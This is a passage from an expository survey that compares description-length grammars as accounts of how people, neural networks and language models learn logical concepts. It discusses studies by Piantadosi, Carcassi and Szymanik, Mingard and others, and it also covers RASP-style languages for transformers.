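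The full grammar beats the model with no preference for short formulas by 2,825 units of log-likelihood. The NAND grammar beats that model by 2,306 units, or 82% as much, so most of the improvement comes from preferring short formulas in some language, even an implausible one. The full grammar beats the grammar with "and", "or" and "not" by only 130 units.

Some of this improvement may come from the NAND model's extra adjustable numbers rather than from formula length. The model with no preference has four, while the NAND model has 24, most of them probabilities for symbols. These probabilities can also capture a tendency to notice some properties more than others.

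The two columns for explained variance show a similar pattern. Without any preference for short formulas, the model still explains 77% of the variance in answers, because the labelled shapes rule out many hypotheses. But it explains almost none of the variance in difficulty, which is what a description length is supposed to predict. With NAND, the model explains 61% of the variance in difficulty, about the same as with the full grammar. With "and", "or" and "not", it explains 70%, the highest of all. These results are good evidence that people prefer short descriptions, but weak evidence about which operators they use.

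The choice of concepts also makes the grammars hard to tell apart. Piantadosi and colleagues picked the 108 concepts by hand, and none is type VI, the parity of three properties. Adding exclusive-or and "iff" shortens the description of type VI more than that of any other type, so an experiment that included type VI would separate these grammars more clearly.

### A primitive can be present but rare

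Participants found "circle exclusive-or blue" harder than "circle or blue". By the simple test, exclusive-or should not be one of their primitives. But the two best grammars in the table contain "iff", which also provides exclusive-or, because "a exclusive-or b" means "a iff not-b".

The two findings are compatible if "iff" is available but rare. In the earlier grammar, "and" and "or" take 2 bits each and a literal takes about 3.6. Suppose we add "iff" with a probability of 1/1,024 (an invented number), so that it takes 10 bits. "Red or square" takes 9.2 bits, and "red or square but not both" takes 17.2, down from 20.3 without "iff". The second concept is still harder than the first, even though the language has an operator for it.

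In this grammar, types I to VI take 3.6, 17.2, 20.3, 25.9, 22.8 and 30.8 bits. Type II comes before types III, IV and V, and type VI comes last, as in the usual order of difficulty for people. If the grammar leaves out "iff", types II and III tie. If exclusive-or and "iff" are as common as "and" and "or", type VI has a shorter description than type III.

We picked the probability to get this result, so it doesn't show that people have a rare "iff". But it fits Piantadosi and colleagues' finding that "iff" and "implies" improved the predictions even though the fitted model gave them low probabilities. The result also shows that the simple test needs a correction. If people find exclusive-or harder than "or", then their description of it is longer than their description of "or". To show that they have no primitive for exclusive-or, we'd have to show that their description of it is as long as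 the full formula.

### Concepts that some grammars can't express

Experiments can distinguish between grammars more easily if the grammars differ in what they can express. None of the grammars in the table can express "there is another shape of the same colour", because they can only describe one shape at a time. People learn this concept fairly quickly. At first, a purely logical grammar predicts their answers as well as one with "there is" and "for all". The two grammars' predictions diverge once participants have seen enough sets to work out the rule.

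Piantadosi and colleagues compared 16 grammars with different sets of such operators on all 108 concepts. The best one adds "there is", "for all" and "at most one" to the full logical grammar. It explains 66% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 58% for the logical grammar alone, and is statistically distinguishable from every other grammar they compared. Adding operators that range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the shapes share", made the predictions worse in every case. In an earlier experiment, described in *Quantification and the language of thought*, Kemp (2009) also found that people generalise over objects more readily than over properties.

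The fit is worse here than for the logical concepts, partly because many participants never learned the harder rules. Someone shown "blue, and there is another shape like it" might settle on "blue", which gives the right answer most of the time. A purely logical grammar can predict that person's errors. Most of the concepts with "there is" or "for all" therefore did little to distinguish the grammars, and the clear result depends on a minority of them.

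### Could an experiment identify the language at all?

Carcassi points out in *Simple Languages of Thought can be Recovered from Learning Data* that researchers had generally assumed, without checking, that experiments could reveal people's primitives. Carcassi and Szymanik (2023) tested this assumption in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data* by simulating participants whose language they knew and trying to infer that language from the participants' answers.

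The study used objects with four yes-or-no properties and 358 candidate languages. Each language has a different set of operators that can express every concept, but could not if any operator were removed. A simulated participant sees some members of a concept, assigns a probability to each possible concept, favouring those with short formulas in its own language, and judges whether the remaining objects belong. A simulated experimenter then uses these answers to calculate the probability of each language.

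Szymanik's *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought* describes 25,776 of these simulated experiments, which varied the number of participants from 1 to 250, the number of examples from 1 to 15, and the strength of the preference for short formulas over three levels. The language was easier to identify with more participants. It was also easier to identify when the preference was stronger, because if participants had no preference for short formulas, their answers would not depend on their language.

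Languages with fewer operators were also easier to identify, probably because a language with many operators gives most concepts fairly short formulas and so makes less distinctive predictions about which concepts are hard. This is a problem for studying human concepts, because the grammars that best fit Piantadosi and colleagues' data are mostly rich ones, which are the hardest to identify from learning data.

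In a second design, participants judged all 16 objects one at a time and learned the right answer after each. When the preference for short formulas was strong, the simulated experimenter identified most of the languages and rarely settled on a wrong one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible didn't help. Carcassi and Szymanik conclude that experiments can in principle identify the vast majority of these languages, but that success depends crucially on the design.

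Real experiments are harder because the simulated experimenter knows that the true language is on the list and that participants choose in the way the model assumes. Real people may use different languages from one another, may stop at a formula that isn't the shortest, and may give each operator a different probability. Szymanik also expects the method to be much harder to use in practice, and argues for narrowing down the languages with better theory instead of searching through them by brute force.

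One way to narrow them down is to test a language from one task on another. Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) did this for memory in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*. They reduced a language they had built for sequences of positions on an octagon to one for sequences of two items, A and B. The remaining instructions are to stay on the same item, switch, and repeat something a given number of times. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have equally complex descriptions in this language, although the second sequence is twice as long.

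Participants heard or saw a sequence repeatedly and had to notice when an item changed. Across five experiments, the length of the shortest description predicted both how well they noticed changes and how complex they found the sequences. It also fitted the results better than six earlier models of how people encode sequences. The logical grammars have not been tested in this way, because Piantadosi and colleagues fitted and compared them on the same kind of task.

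### Measures without operators

Some rival measures avoid the choice of operators altogether. Vigo's measure asks how many members stay members when we change one property. In type II, the members are the red squares and the objects that are neither red nor square. If we change the size of every member, they all remain members. If we change whether they are red, or whether they are square, none do. The three shares are therefore 0 for "red", 0 for "square" and 1 for "large". Vigo combines them into

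complexity = number of members / (1 + √(sum of the squared shares))

which gives 4/(1 + 1) = 2 for type II. In type VI, changing any property turns every member into a non-member, so all three shares are 0 and the complexity is 4. The values for types I to VI are 1.66, 2, 2.14, 2.14, 2.34 and 4, which is close to the usual human order.

For the 41 types with the smaller group labelled as examples, this measure explained 64% of the variance in Feldman's data, compared with 42% for corrected formula lengths. It also covers the effect of labelling, because the number of members is part of the formula. For example, "red and square" scores 1 and "red or square" scores 1.54. Across all 76 versions, the measure explained 42% of the variance, less than Feldman's 50%, but Feldman used labelling as a separate predictor.

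The measure still depends on the choice of properties. If we replace "square" with "matching", which is true of red squares and of objects that are neither red nor square, type II depends on only one property. Its complexity then falls from 2 to 1.66, the same as type I.

Better data have since strengthened the case for formula length. Vigo repeated the experiment in 2013 with pictures of flasks and gave participants the same study time regardless of the number of properties. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) compared several measures on these data. Formula length explained at least 91% of the variance in five of the six families. In the largest family, it explained 69%, compared with about 85% for a newer version of Vigo's measure and 92% for the paper's own measure. The formula lengths came from Feldman's 2003 catalogue, which still contained the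 errors, so the results support the formulas Feldman's method found, which were not always the shortest.

### The order of difficulty depends on the stimuli

Pape and colleagues collect evidence that people sometimes learn the six types in a different order of difficulty from the usual one: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II moves from second easiest to second hardest. Adults show this order when they sort colours that vary in hue, brightness and saturation, which are hard to attend to separately. Children and rhesus monkeys also find type II harder than the other intermediate types, although the studies of them don't establish the rest of the order. Pape and colleagues also report that, even with ordinary shapes, people find type II easier than types III to V only when the instructions encourage them to look for rules or attend to particular properties.

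Models based on remembered examples can explain both orders. Piantadosi and colleagues found that one did badly, but they tested only that one, on concepts chosen for their logical structure. In Robert Nosofsky's version, the probability of calling an object a member is its similarity to remembered members divided by its similarity to all remembered examples. Each difference in a property reduces similarity, and a learner can pay more attention to some properties than to others.

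Suppose each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3 (an invented number) and the learner has already seen all eight objects. With equal attention to the three properties, the learner classifies type II correctly 64% of the time and type IV 72% of the time. Size doesn't matter in type II, so the learner can shift attention from size to the other two properties, which raises accuracy to 76%. Ignoring a property doesn't help in type IV, because all three matter equally. Whether type II is easier than type IV therefore depends on whether the learner can ignore the irrelevant property, and size is much easier to ignore than the brightness of a colour.

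Pape and colleagues' own measure has a similar explanation. It adds up how uncertain someone would be about whether an object belongs to the concept after learning zero, one, two and three of its properties. If the learner knows the most useful properties, type II scores 2 and type IV scores 2.31, which matches the usual order. If we average over all choices of properties, type II scores 2.67 and type IV stays at 2.31, which matches the other order.

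The table compares these measures with both orders. The rank correlation is 1 if a measure orders the six types as people do, and −1 if it puts them in the opposite order.

| Measure | Usual order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", as Feldman published | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| "And", "or", "not", corrected | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| With exclusive-or and "iff", literals | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| With a rare "iff", bits | 0.94 | 0.49 |
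| Vigo's measure | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Pape and colleagues, most useful properties | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Pape and colleagues, average over properties | 0.58 | 1.00 |

With only six types, small differences between these numbers mean little. But no measure matches both orders, and none of the grammars comes close to matching the second. A grammar that treats "red", "square" and "large" as separate primitives assumes that the learner can pick out each property, which may be why the grammars do worse on colours whose properties people can't easily separate.

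Type VI is the hardest in both orders. This is strong evidence against a grammar in which exclusive-or and "iff" take as few bits as "and" and "or", because type VI then has fewer literals than types III and IV. It doesn't rule out a grammar in which "iff" is rare, because if each use takes 10 bits, type VI still has the longest description of the six.

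## Testing a grammar against how neural networks learn concepts

A researcher can train a million small networks on every concept of a given size, which no study of people could do. As with people, if concepts with longer formulas in some language are harder for a network to learn, that language predicts learning difficulty and may resemble the terms in which the network learns.

### All the concepts with four properties

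Carcassi and Szymanik trained 25 networks on each of the 65,536 concepts that can be defined using four yes-or-no properties, about 1.6 million networks in all. Each network had one input per property, two hidden layers of 16 units, and an output for its confidence that an object belonged to the concept. Each trained for 400 passes through the data. They measured effort by averaging the loss, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability, over the whole run. A network that learns quickly has a low average because its loss is low for most of the run.

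They compared this effort with the length of the concept's shortest formula in each of 358 languages, which had the same properties but different operators. They used rank correlation, which depends only on order, because the theory gives no basis for predicting how much harder one extra operator should make a concept.

The correlation was positive in every language, but it ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. Formula length accounts for 59% of the variance in the ranks in the best language and 5% in the worst. Most of the difference comes from exclusive-or and "if and only if". The correlation is high in languages with neither operator and drops sharply in languages with either one. Carcassi and Szymanik point out that these operators allow short formulas for concepts whose members can't be separated from the non-members by a weighted sum of the properties. Earlier work had found that networks learn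 such concepts slowly.

The correlation therefore stays positive when the operators change, and Feldman could cite this to support the view that complexity is a property of the concept. But a positive correlation is easy to get with languages that have so much in common. In all of them, a single property has the shortest possible description, and a concept that depends on all four properties in an irregular way has a long one.

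The languages also share their properties, which Carcassi and Szymanik say is necessary for them to describe the same objects. Languages with different properties can sometimes do this too. For example, "red" and "matching" (red and square, or neither) distinguish the same four kinds of object as "red" and "square". If we give a network "matching" as an input in place of "square", the concept "red and square, or neither" still has the same members but now depends on a single input, so the network will learn it as easily as it learned "square" before. This is a problem for Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's claim that ease of learning measures "the meanings themselves", because ease of learning depends on how the inputs present those meanings. They raise the same objection to estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, because writing quantifiers as binary strings in a different way can change which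 one comes out as more complex.

The strength of the correlation suggests that these networks have no parity operator that takes few bits. However, every operator counts equally in these languages, so the result doesn't rule out a parity operator that takes many bits, like the rare "iff" that fits the human data.

### Why ties matter

Languages with more operators also fitted better, both among those with parity operators and among those without. Carcassi and Szymanik warn that ties in length may explain this. With all nine operators, no concept needs more than 8 symbols, so thousands of concepts have the same length.

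A tie can raise or lower a rank correlation. Suppose four concepts take increasing effort to learn, and a language orders them correctly by length except that it swaps the last two. The rank correlation is 0.80. If a second language gives the last two concepts the same length but otherwise matches the first, its correlation is 0.95, although it orders no more pairs correctly. If the first language had ordered all four concepts correctly, its correlation would have been 1, and the same tie would have lowered it to 0.95.

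So a rich language can score well partly by making no prediction where a smaller language makes a wrong one. It would help to report how many pairs of concepts each language puts in order and how many of those it orders correctly.

### Number words in language models

Carcassi and Szymanik's networks started from random weights, whereas a large language model has already learned a great deal before anyone shows it a new concept. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld tested four large language models from 2024 on invented number words. For example, they might tell a model that Alice has "bnik" of the apples if she has 10 of 15 but not if she has 3 of 10, and then ask whether she has "bnik" of them if she has 10 of 20. Each prompt included ten examples that fit the word and ten that did not.

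They measured complexity by the number of operators in a concept's shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, so it is in class 1. "Between 5 and 10" means "more than 5 and less than 10", which has three, so it is in class 3. They sampled 18 concepts from each of five classes. They discarded any concept that nearly matched a simpler one, because a model could score well on it by learning the simpler concept.

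Average accuracy fell from 83% in class 1 to 66% in class 5 for Gemma-2-9B, and from 90% to 74% for the larger Qwen2-72B. The correlations between complexity and accuracy were between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models, but each was computed from only five class averages. Averaging removes the differences between concepts in the same class. If accuracy fell steadily from 83% to 66%, and concepts within a class varied with a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented number), the correlation would be about −0.9 across the five averages but only about −0.45 across the 90 individual concepts. The second correlation measures how well a formula's length predicts accuracy on a particular concept.

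The classes also depend on the grammar. If we make "between" a primitive, "between 5 and 10" moves from class 3 to class 1. "Less than 5 or more than 17" stays in class 3, because "between" describes the numbers this concept excludes and the grammar has no "not". We could sort the existing accuracies into the new classes to see whether the trend still holds, without running the models again.

Counting bits instead of operators would also change the classes, because it would include the numbers in a description. The grammar allows any whole number from 0 to 100, so each one adds about 6.7 bits. "Between 5 and 10" contains two numbers and "less than 5" contains one, so "between 5 and 10" would still have the longer description even if "between" were a primitive.

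The same task could show whether a model treats "between" as a primitive. "Less than 5 or more than 17" and "between 4 and 18" have three operators each, and each concept includes exactly the numbers the other excludes. The prompts contain equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives the same score on both. If a model is consistently better at "between 4 and 18", its description of that concept is probably shorter than its description of the other. The model may have learned the primitive because English has a common word for "between" but not for its complement.

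### When two rules fit the same examples

Accuracy is an indirect measure of a preference for short descriptions. We can test for the preference directly by giving a model examples that fit two rules and seeing which rule it follows. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4 in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, using labelled strings of five to seven bits. In one kind of prompt, the label always matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. When the two rules disagreed on the final string, GPT-4 tended to follow the first bit. If the examples fitted only the majority rule, it tended to follow that instead.

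A single bit has a shorter formula than a majority of three in any grammar that takes the bits as its properties, so this result doesn't depend on which operators the grammar has. But the first bit is also the most conspicuous. Copying the fourth bit would have been a better simple rule, since its formula is just as short and the bit is less conspicuous.

Their other experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of symbols. In half of the training sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in the other half it depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can fit both kinds of sequence, but the trained transformers still used the simpler rule when it was enough.

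Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem. The more flexible rule spreads its probability over more sequences, so it assigns less to a sequence that the simple rule also fits. The penalty is roughly ½ log₂ T bits for each adjustable number in the rule, where T is the sequence length. With three symbols, the simple rule has 6 adjustable numbers and the flexible one has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalty is about 25 bits for the simple rule and 222 for the flexible one, so the flexible rule has to fit the sequence better by nearly 200 bits to be the better explanation.

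However, transformers trained only on the flexible kind of sequence showed no such preference. Given a sequence in which each symbol depended only on the one before it, they still used the previous three. So the architecture alone doesn't produce the preference in this setting. The models with the preference learned to treat the simple rule as a separate hypothesis because simple sequences were common in their training data. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have different languages, and a grammar that fits one may not fit the other.

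### How much data a longer rule needs

The theory behind the experiment by Marty and colleagues predicts more than an order. A rule has a fixed cost, its description length L, and an extra cost D for each example, because it predicts the labels less well than the best possible rule. The total for N examples is L + N × D. A learner that minimises this total switches from rule 1 to a longer but more accurate rule 2 at

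N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule based on a digit's colour takes 200 bits and wastes 0.4 bits per image, while a rule based on its shape takes 3,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per image. The switch from colour to shape should come at 8,000 images.

Marty and colleagues varied both parts of this formula. When they made the colour a less reliable guide to the label, networks stopped relying on it sooner. When they increased the number of different watermarks a network would have to memorise, networks needed more data before they relied on the watermarks. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both cues for a while.

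More data can therefore make a network worse. As the data grows, a network might switch from colour to shape, which is the cue we want it to use, and then from shape to watermarks, which predict the labels even better but won't appear on new images. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can keep a network using the simpler, more reliable cue.

L came from training runs. Replacing it with a length from a grammar would test the grammar more strictly than a rank correlation does, because a grammar can predict the right order of rules but the wrong amount of data. For example, if another grammar made the shape rule 700 bits shorter, the predicted switch would move from 8,000 images to 6,000, but the order of the two rules would stay the same.

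### The rules that a model states

We can also ask a language model to state the rule. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave models the "wudsy" task from Piantadosi and colleagues, with the shapes described in words. They used 112 rules, 34 of which need only logical operators. On those 34, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of each list, compared with 93.2% for people.

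They then asked GPT-4 to state its rule as well as label the objects. Its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its rules were often longer than necessary. For "small and blue", it gave "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", which lists every shape. By the end of the list, its rule was equivalent to the true one for 44% of the logical rules, compared with 82% for the best rule in a model like the one by Piantadosi and colleagues.

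GPT-4 did worst on exclusive-or. The rules it stated for three such concepts fitted only 74%, 71% and 53% of the labels it had seen. The first experiment suggests a parity operator, although these poor fits seem to add to the evidence against one. In that experiment, GPT-4 labelled at least about 85% of the three concepts' objects correctly on average, even assuming that all its errors fell on them. So it could sort objects by exclusive-or better than its stated rules would allow, at least when nobody asked it for a rule. The length of a stated rule may therefore reflect how a model writes more than how it classifies.

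Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-7B, to reproduce the proportion of people who gave each answer. On new lists of objects, it explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than the grammar-based model did. When fine-tuned on the correct labels instead, it explained only 57.6% of the variance. Someone who just wants to predict answers may therefore do better without a grammar, but the grammar gives a reason why one concept is harder than another.

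### The mistakes of current models

Reasoning models now solve most small puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), so their mistakes are more informative than their accuracy. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to these puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*.

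For each wrong answer, they looked for a program that produces it. They started from a correct program for the puzzle, had a language model propose changes to a few lines, and deleted any lines that no longer affected the result. They ran each new program and kept those that gave exactly that wrong answer. This method found a matching program for 51% to 63% of the models' wrong answers, depending on the model and its settings.

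Changing a line can make other lines unnecessary but can't add any, so the method is biased towards short programs. To measure the bias, LeGris and colleagues applied the same procedure to correct answers. The table shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than these control programs, on puzzles that every model and some people got wrong. The reasoning effort setting determines how much a model works through a problem before answering.

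| Model | Accuracy on all 400 puzzles | Programs for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% shorter |

In one puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and picks the one that fits its surroundings. Some people's wrong answers match a program that always uses the same reflection, which makes 14 lines unnecessary. The models' mistakes show the same tendency to simplify.

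The three rows for GPT-OSS-120B are the most interesting because the weights are the same in each. The model presumably has the same primitives at every setting but searches for longer at some than at others. The length of the rule it settles on therefore depends on its effort as well as its language, just as people may stop at a formula that isn't the shortest.

The comparison uses only one programming language, which its author wrote to solve these puzzles. If that language had a primitive for "the orientation that fits the surroundings", the correct program would be much shorter, and the program for the wrong answer would hardly be simpler. The method also can't find a wrong rule that is longer than the right one. Such rules could account for some of the unexplained answers.

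The benchmark in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) has a similar limitation. Its observations and hypotheses are written in first-order logic, and it gives the highest marks to hypotheses that are both correct and the simplest. A model could lose marks for giving a hypothesis that is simplest in some other language.

### Simple concepts in random networks

Networks favour simple concepts even before training. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) gave networks random weights and recorded which concept each one computed. Seven properties give 128 possible objects, so a concept is a string of 128 bits, one for each object. They estimated its complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings that repeat earlier parts. Across 100 million random settings of the weights, a concept's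 probability fell roughly exponentially as K rose.

This matters because the number of concepts with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple concept as a complex one. If all concepts were equally likely, nearly every network would compute a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half of the objects and tested them on the other half. About 18 billion billion concepts fit any given set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the other half. The trained networks did much better than that when the true concept was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. When training started from larger random weights, the preference for simple concepts weakened and the networks made more mistakes on simple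 ones. So the strength of the preference depends on the size of the initial weights, which is set independently of the concept.

Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results, but parity is an exception. Written as a string, the parity of seven properties is highly regular, because the second half is the first with zeros and ones swapped, and the same pattern holds within each half. It is therefore simpler than most strings by a Lempel–Ziv measure, but a formula for it without exclusive-or is very long. According to earlier work that Carcassi and Szymanik cite, simple networks with random weights very rarely compute parity, so formula length is the better guide for this concept.

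### Two other reasons a concept might be easy

A correlation between formula length and learning could come from something simpler that affects both, such as the share of objects that belong to the concept. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that random networks favour concepts with very few or very many members, and that this bias grows with the number of layers. It still finds some bias towards simple concepts among those with the same number of members.

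The share of objects that belong to a concept also affects Carcassi and Szymanik's measure of effort. If 1 object in 16 is a member, a network that has learned only this share and gives every object a probability of 1/16 has an average loss of 0.34 bits. If half are members, the same strategy gives a loss of 1 bit. The first concept therefore looks easier to learn, although neither network has learned anything about the objects' properties. This can't explain most of the correlation, because 79% of the concepts have between 6 and 10 members, and for those the strategy gives a loss between 0.95 and 1 bit. The effect matters more in studies that use a small selection of concepts.

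The other candidate is sensitivity, which is how often changing one property of an object changes its label. Total influence measures this by counting, for each object, the properties that would flip the label if changed, and averaging the counts over all objects. It is 1 for "red" and 3 for the parity of three properties. The six types of concept from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins each contain four of the eight objects, so they differ only in their sensitivity and their formulas.

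| Type | Total influence | Literals with "and", "or", "not" | Literals with exclusive-or and "iff" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Total influence has a rank correlation of 0.81 with formula length in the language without parity operators and 0.04 in the language with them. So even if a network had no preference for short formulas, and concepts were hard for it to learn only because of their high total influence, its results would fit the first language and not the second. Carcassi and Szymanik found this same pattern.

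This isn't an accident of the six types. Khrapchenko's bound on formula length counts pairs of a member and a non-member that differ in one property, and total influence counts the same pairs. If a share p of the objects are members and the total influence is I, the bound becomes

number of literals ≥ I² / (4p(1 − p))

or simply I² if half of the objects are members. The bound applies to every language without parity operators, because each of their two-input operators is an "and" or an "or" with some "not"s added. Sensitive concepts must have long formulas in all of those languages, and adding exclusive-or removes the requirement. Carcassi and Szymanik's correlations don't show whether the networks responded to the formulas or to the sensitivity. They could find out from their existing data by comparing only concepts with the same number of members and the same total influence.

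Some measures of simplicity are too coarse for such a comparison. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) uses the degree of a concept. Any concept can be written as a weighted sum of parities, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest parity in the sum. The paper treats degree as a rough description length in a language whose primitives are parities, and cites evidence that many kinds of network prefer low degrees. But 80% of the concepts with four properties have degree 4, the maximum, so degree doesn't distinguish most of them from each other.

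### Comparing several grammars in one test

A better test would start with several grammars and look for concepts that they rank differently by description length. Types III and IV are a good pair because they have the same share of members and the same total influence.

| Grammar | Type III, literals | Type IV, literals | Should be easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not" | 4 | 5 | III |
| With "if … then … else" | 3 | 5 | III |
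| With "at most one of" | 4 | 3 | IV |
| With both | 3 | 3 | neither |

If networks learn type IV faster, neither sensitivity nor the share of members can explain it, and the first two grammars are wrong about this pair. One pair is weak evidence, so the test needs many pairs of concepts with more properties. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) sampled concepts with five properties by their degree and total influence, but could not do the same for six because its method requires calculating both numbers for every possible concept. A test of grammars can avoid calculating them for every concept by generating random formulas from each grammar, calculating the share of members and total influence for each formula, and keeping the ones that match. Finding the shortest formulas then takes the most computation, but the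 bound above can sometimes show that a formula is already minimal.

The researcher should choose the grammars and the number of bits for each operator before training any networks. The networks should vary in architecture and initial weight size, since Mingard and colleagues found that the initial weights can change a network's bias towards simplicity. Measuring how the networks label objects left out of training is also useful, because a network can fit its training labels quickly and still generalise badly.

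*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) has a useful scoring method for language models. It gives each hypothesis a starting bias, which is a baseline plus a complexity penalty, and estimates the penalty's weight from the model's answers. It treats a positive weight as evidence that the model penalises complexity. To compare grammars, we would estimate one weight for each and see which grammar best predicts answers on concepts not used in the estimate. A positive weight isn't enough, because length correlated with effort in all 358 of Carcassi and Szymanik's languages. Each grammar should also predict answers better than a model that uses only the share of members and the total influence.

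Before testing networks, the researcher should try the test on simulated learners whose language is known, as Carcassi and Szymanik did for experiments on people. Their conclusion was optimistic, but Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik now say that the same study succeeded in well under 1% of the simulated experiments. If the scoring can't distinguish two grammars when the answer is known, training more networks won't help, and the researcher needs different concepts.

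## Taking the language from the model instead of the analyst

So far, analysts have written every grammar, and researchers have used experiments on people and networks only to choose among them. Anyone who thinks complexity depends on the learner can object that we should measure a network's concepts in the network's own language. We could derive that language from the network's architecture, or look for the language that describes many of the network's concepts in the fewest total bits, including the bits needed to define the language.

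### A programming language made of transformer parts

A transformer works on all positions of a text at once. For each position, its attention layers average information from other positions, while its feed-forward layers transform each position separately. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) turned these operations into a programming language called RASP. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that pass a test. For each position, "aggregate" averages a value over the positions paired with it. Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using the others. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

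This program counts how often each letter of a word occurs in it:

    same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
    count = selector_width(same)

For "hello", the first line makes a five-by-five grid in which the row for each "l" has marks in both "l" columns. The second line counts the marks in each row, giving 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Attention can only average, so to get a count we put a start marker before the word, let every row select it too, and give the marker the value 1 and every letter the value 0. A letter that occurs c times then gets an average of 1/(c + 1), which is 1/3 for "l", and an elementwise operation turns 1/3 into 2. The program therefore needs one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer.

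Parity takes only one more step, which is to count the ones and test whether the count is odd. RASP allows any elementwise function, so the test for oddness is effectively a primitive. But a real feed-forward layer would have to give opposite answers for 1/51 and 1/52 to tell 50 ones from 51, and transformers trained on parity do badly on longer inputs. RASP describes what some setting of the weights could compute, which may be very different from what a transformer learns in training.

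### Restricting the language to what transformers learn

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore restricted RASP to a version they call RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers, and the only arithmetic programs can do on positions is to compare two of them or move to a neighbouring one. They conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. This conjecture is based on a version of MDL in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits.

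They tested seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | trained up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | yes | trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | yes | trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
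| Copy a sequence with repeats | no | failed |
| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Parity | no | no better than chance with five extra tokens |

This fits the conjecture, but when Zhou and colleagues chose the restrictions, researchers already knew that parity and addition were hard for transformers. The experiments in which they changed a task are better evidence. When a transformer writes down the running parity after each 1 in the input, every step needs only a short program, and all the models trained on lengths up to 40 were perfectly accurate at length 50. But when the task was to find the most frequent symbol, a scratchpad that looks natural to people but needs a longer program made the results worse.

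Addition gives some evidence about program length itself. With extra symbols to mark matching digits, addition has a RASP-L program whether the answer starts with the first digit or the last. The program is much shorter when the answer starts with the last digit, because each carry then depends only on the previous step. Transformers learned this version faster and generalized to longer chains of carries, which they did not do with the usual order. They did generalize with the usual order once the training data included many long chains. This is what MDL would predict if the longer program needs more varied data to rule out shortcuts.

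In another experiment, RASP-L and ordinary logical formulas lead to different predictions. The task was to decide whether 20 bits are all true, but the last five were true in every training example. The shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not" that fits these examples has 15 literals and ignores the last five bits. A preference for low-degree concepts also predicts that the model will ignore them. In RASP-L, a one-line program can check for a false bit anywhere, and ignoring the last five positions would make it longer. The trained transformer was right on every test input, including those where the only false bit was one of the last five. Zhou and colleagues add that plain feed-forward networks don't behave this way, so the result depends on the architecture.

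Zhou and colleagues concede that several lines of RASP-L can sometimes fit into one layer, so a program's length doesn't exactly measure how many layers a transformer needs to run it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the more basic concern that a large transformer with random weights probably mixes many computations together, so training won't necessarily find a short program easily, even if one exists.

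### Programs that count

C-RASP, short for "counting RASP", is precise enough for proofs. Its programs count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. "More a's than b's" is a single comparison at any length. Khrapchenko's bound shows that a formula using only "and", "or" and "not" needs at least 2,601 literals to express the same concept for strings of 101 letters. But no C-RASP program can express "the last letter other than e is b", which a person would probably call simple.

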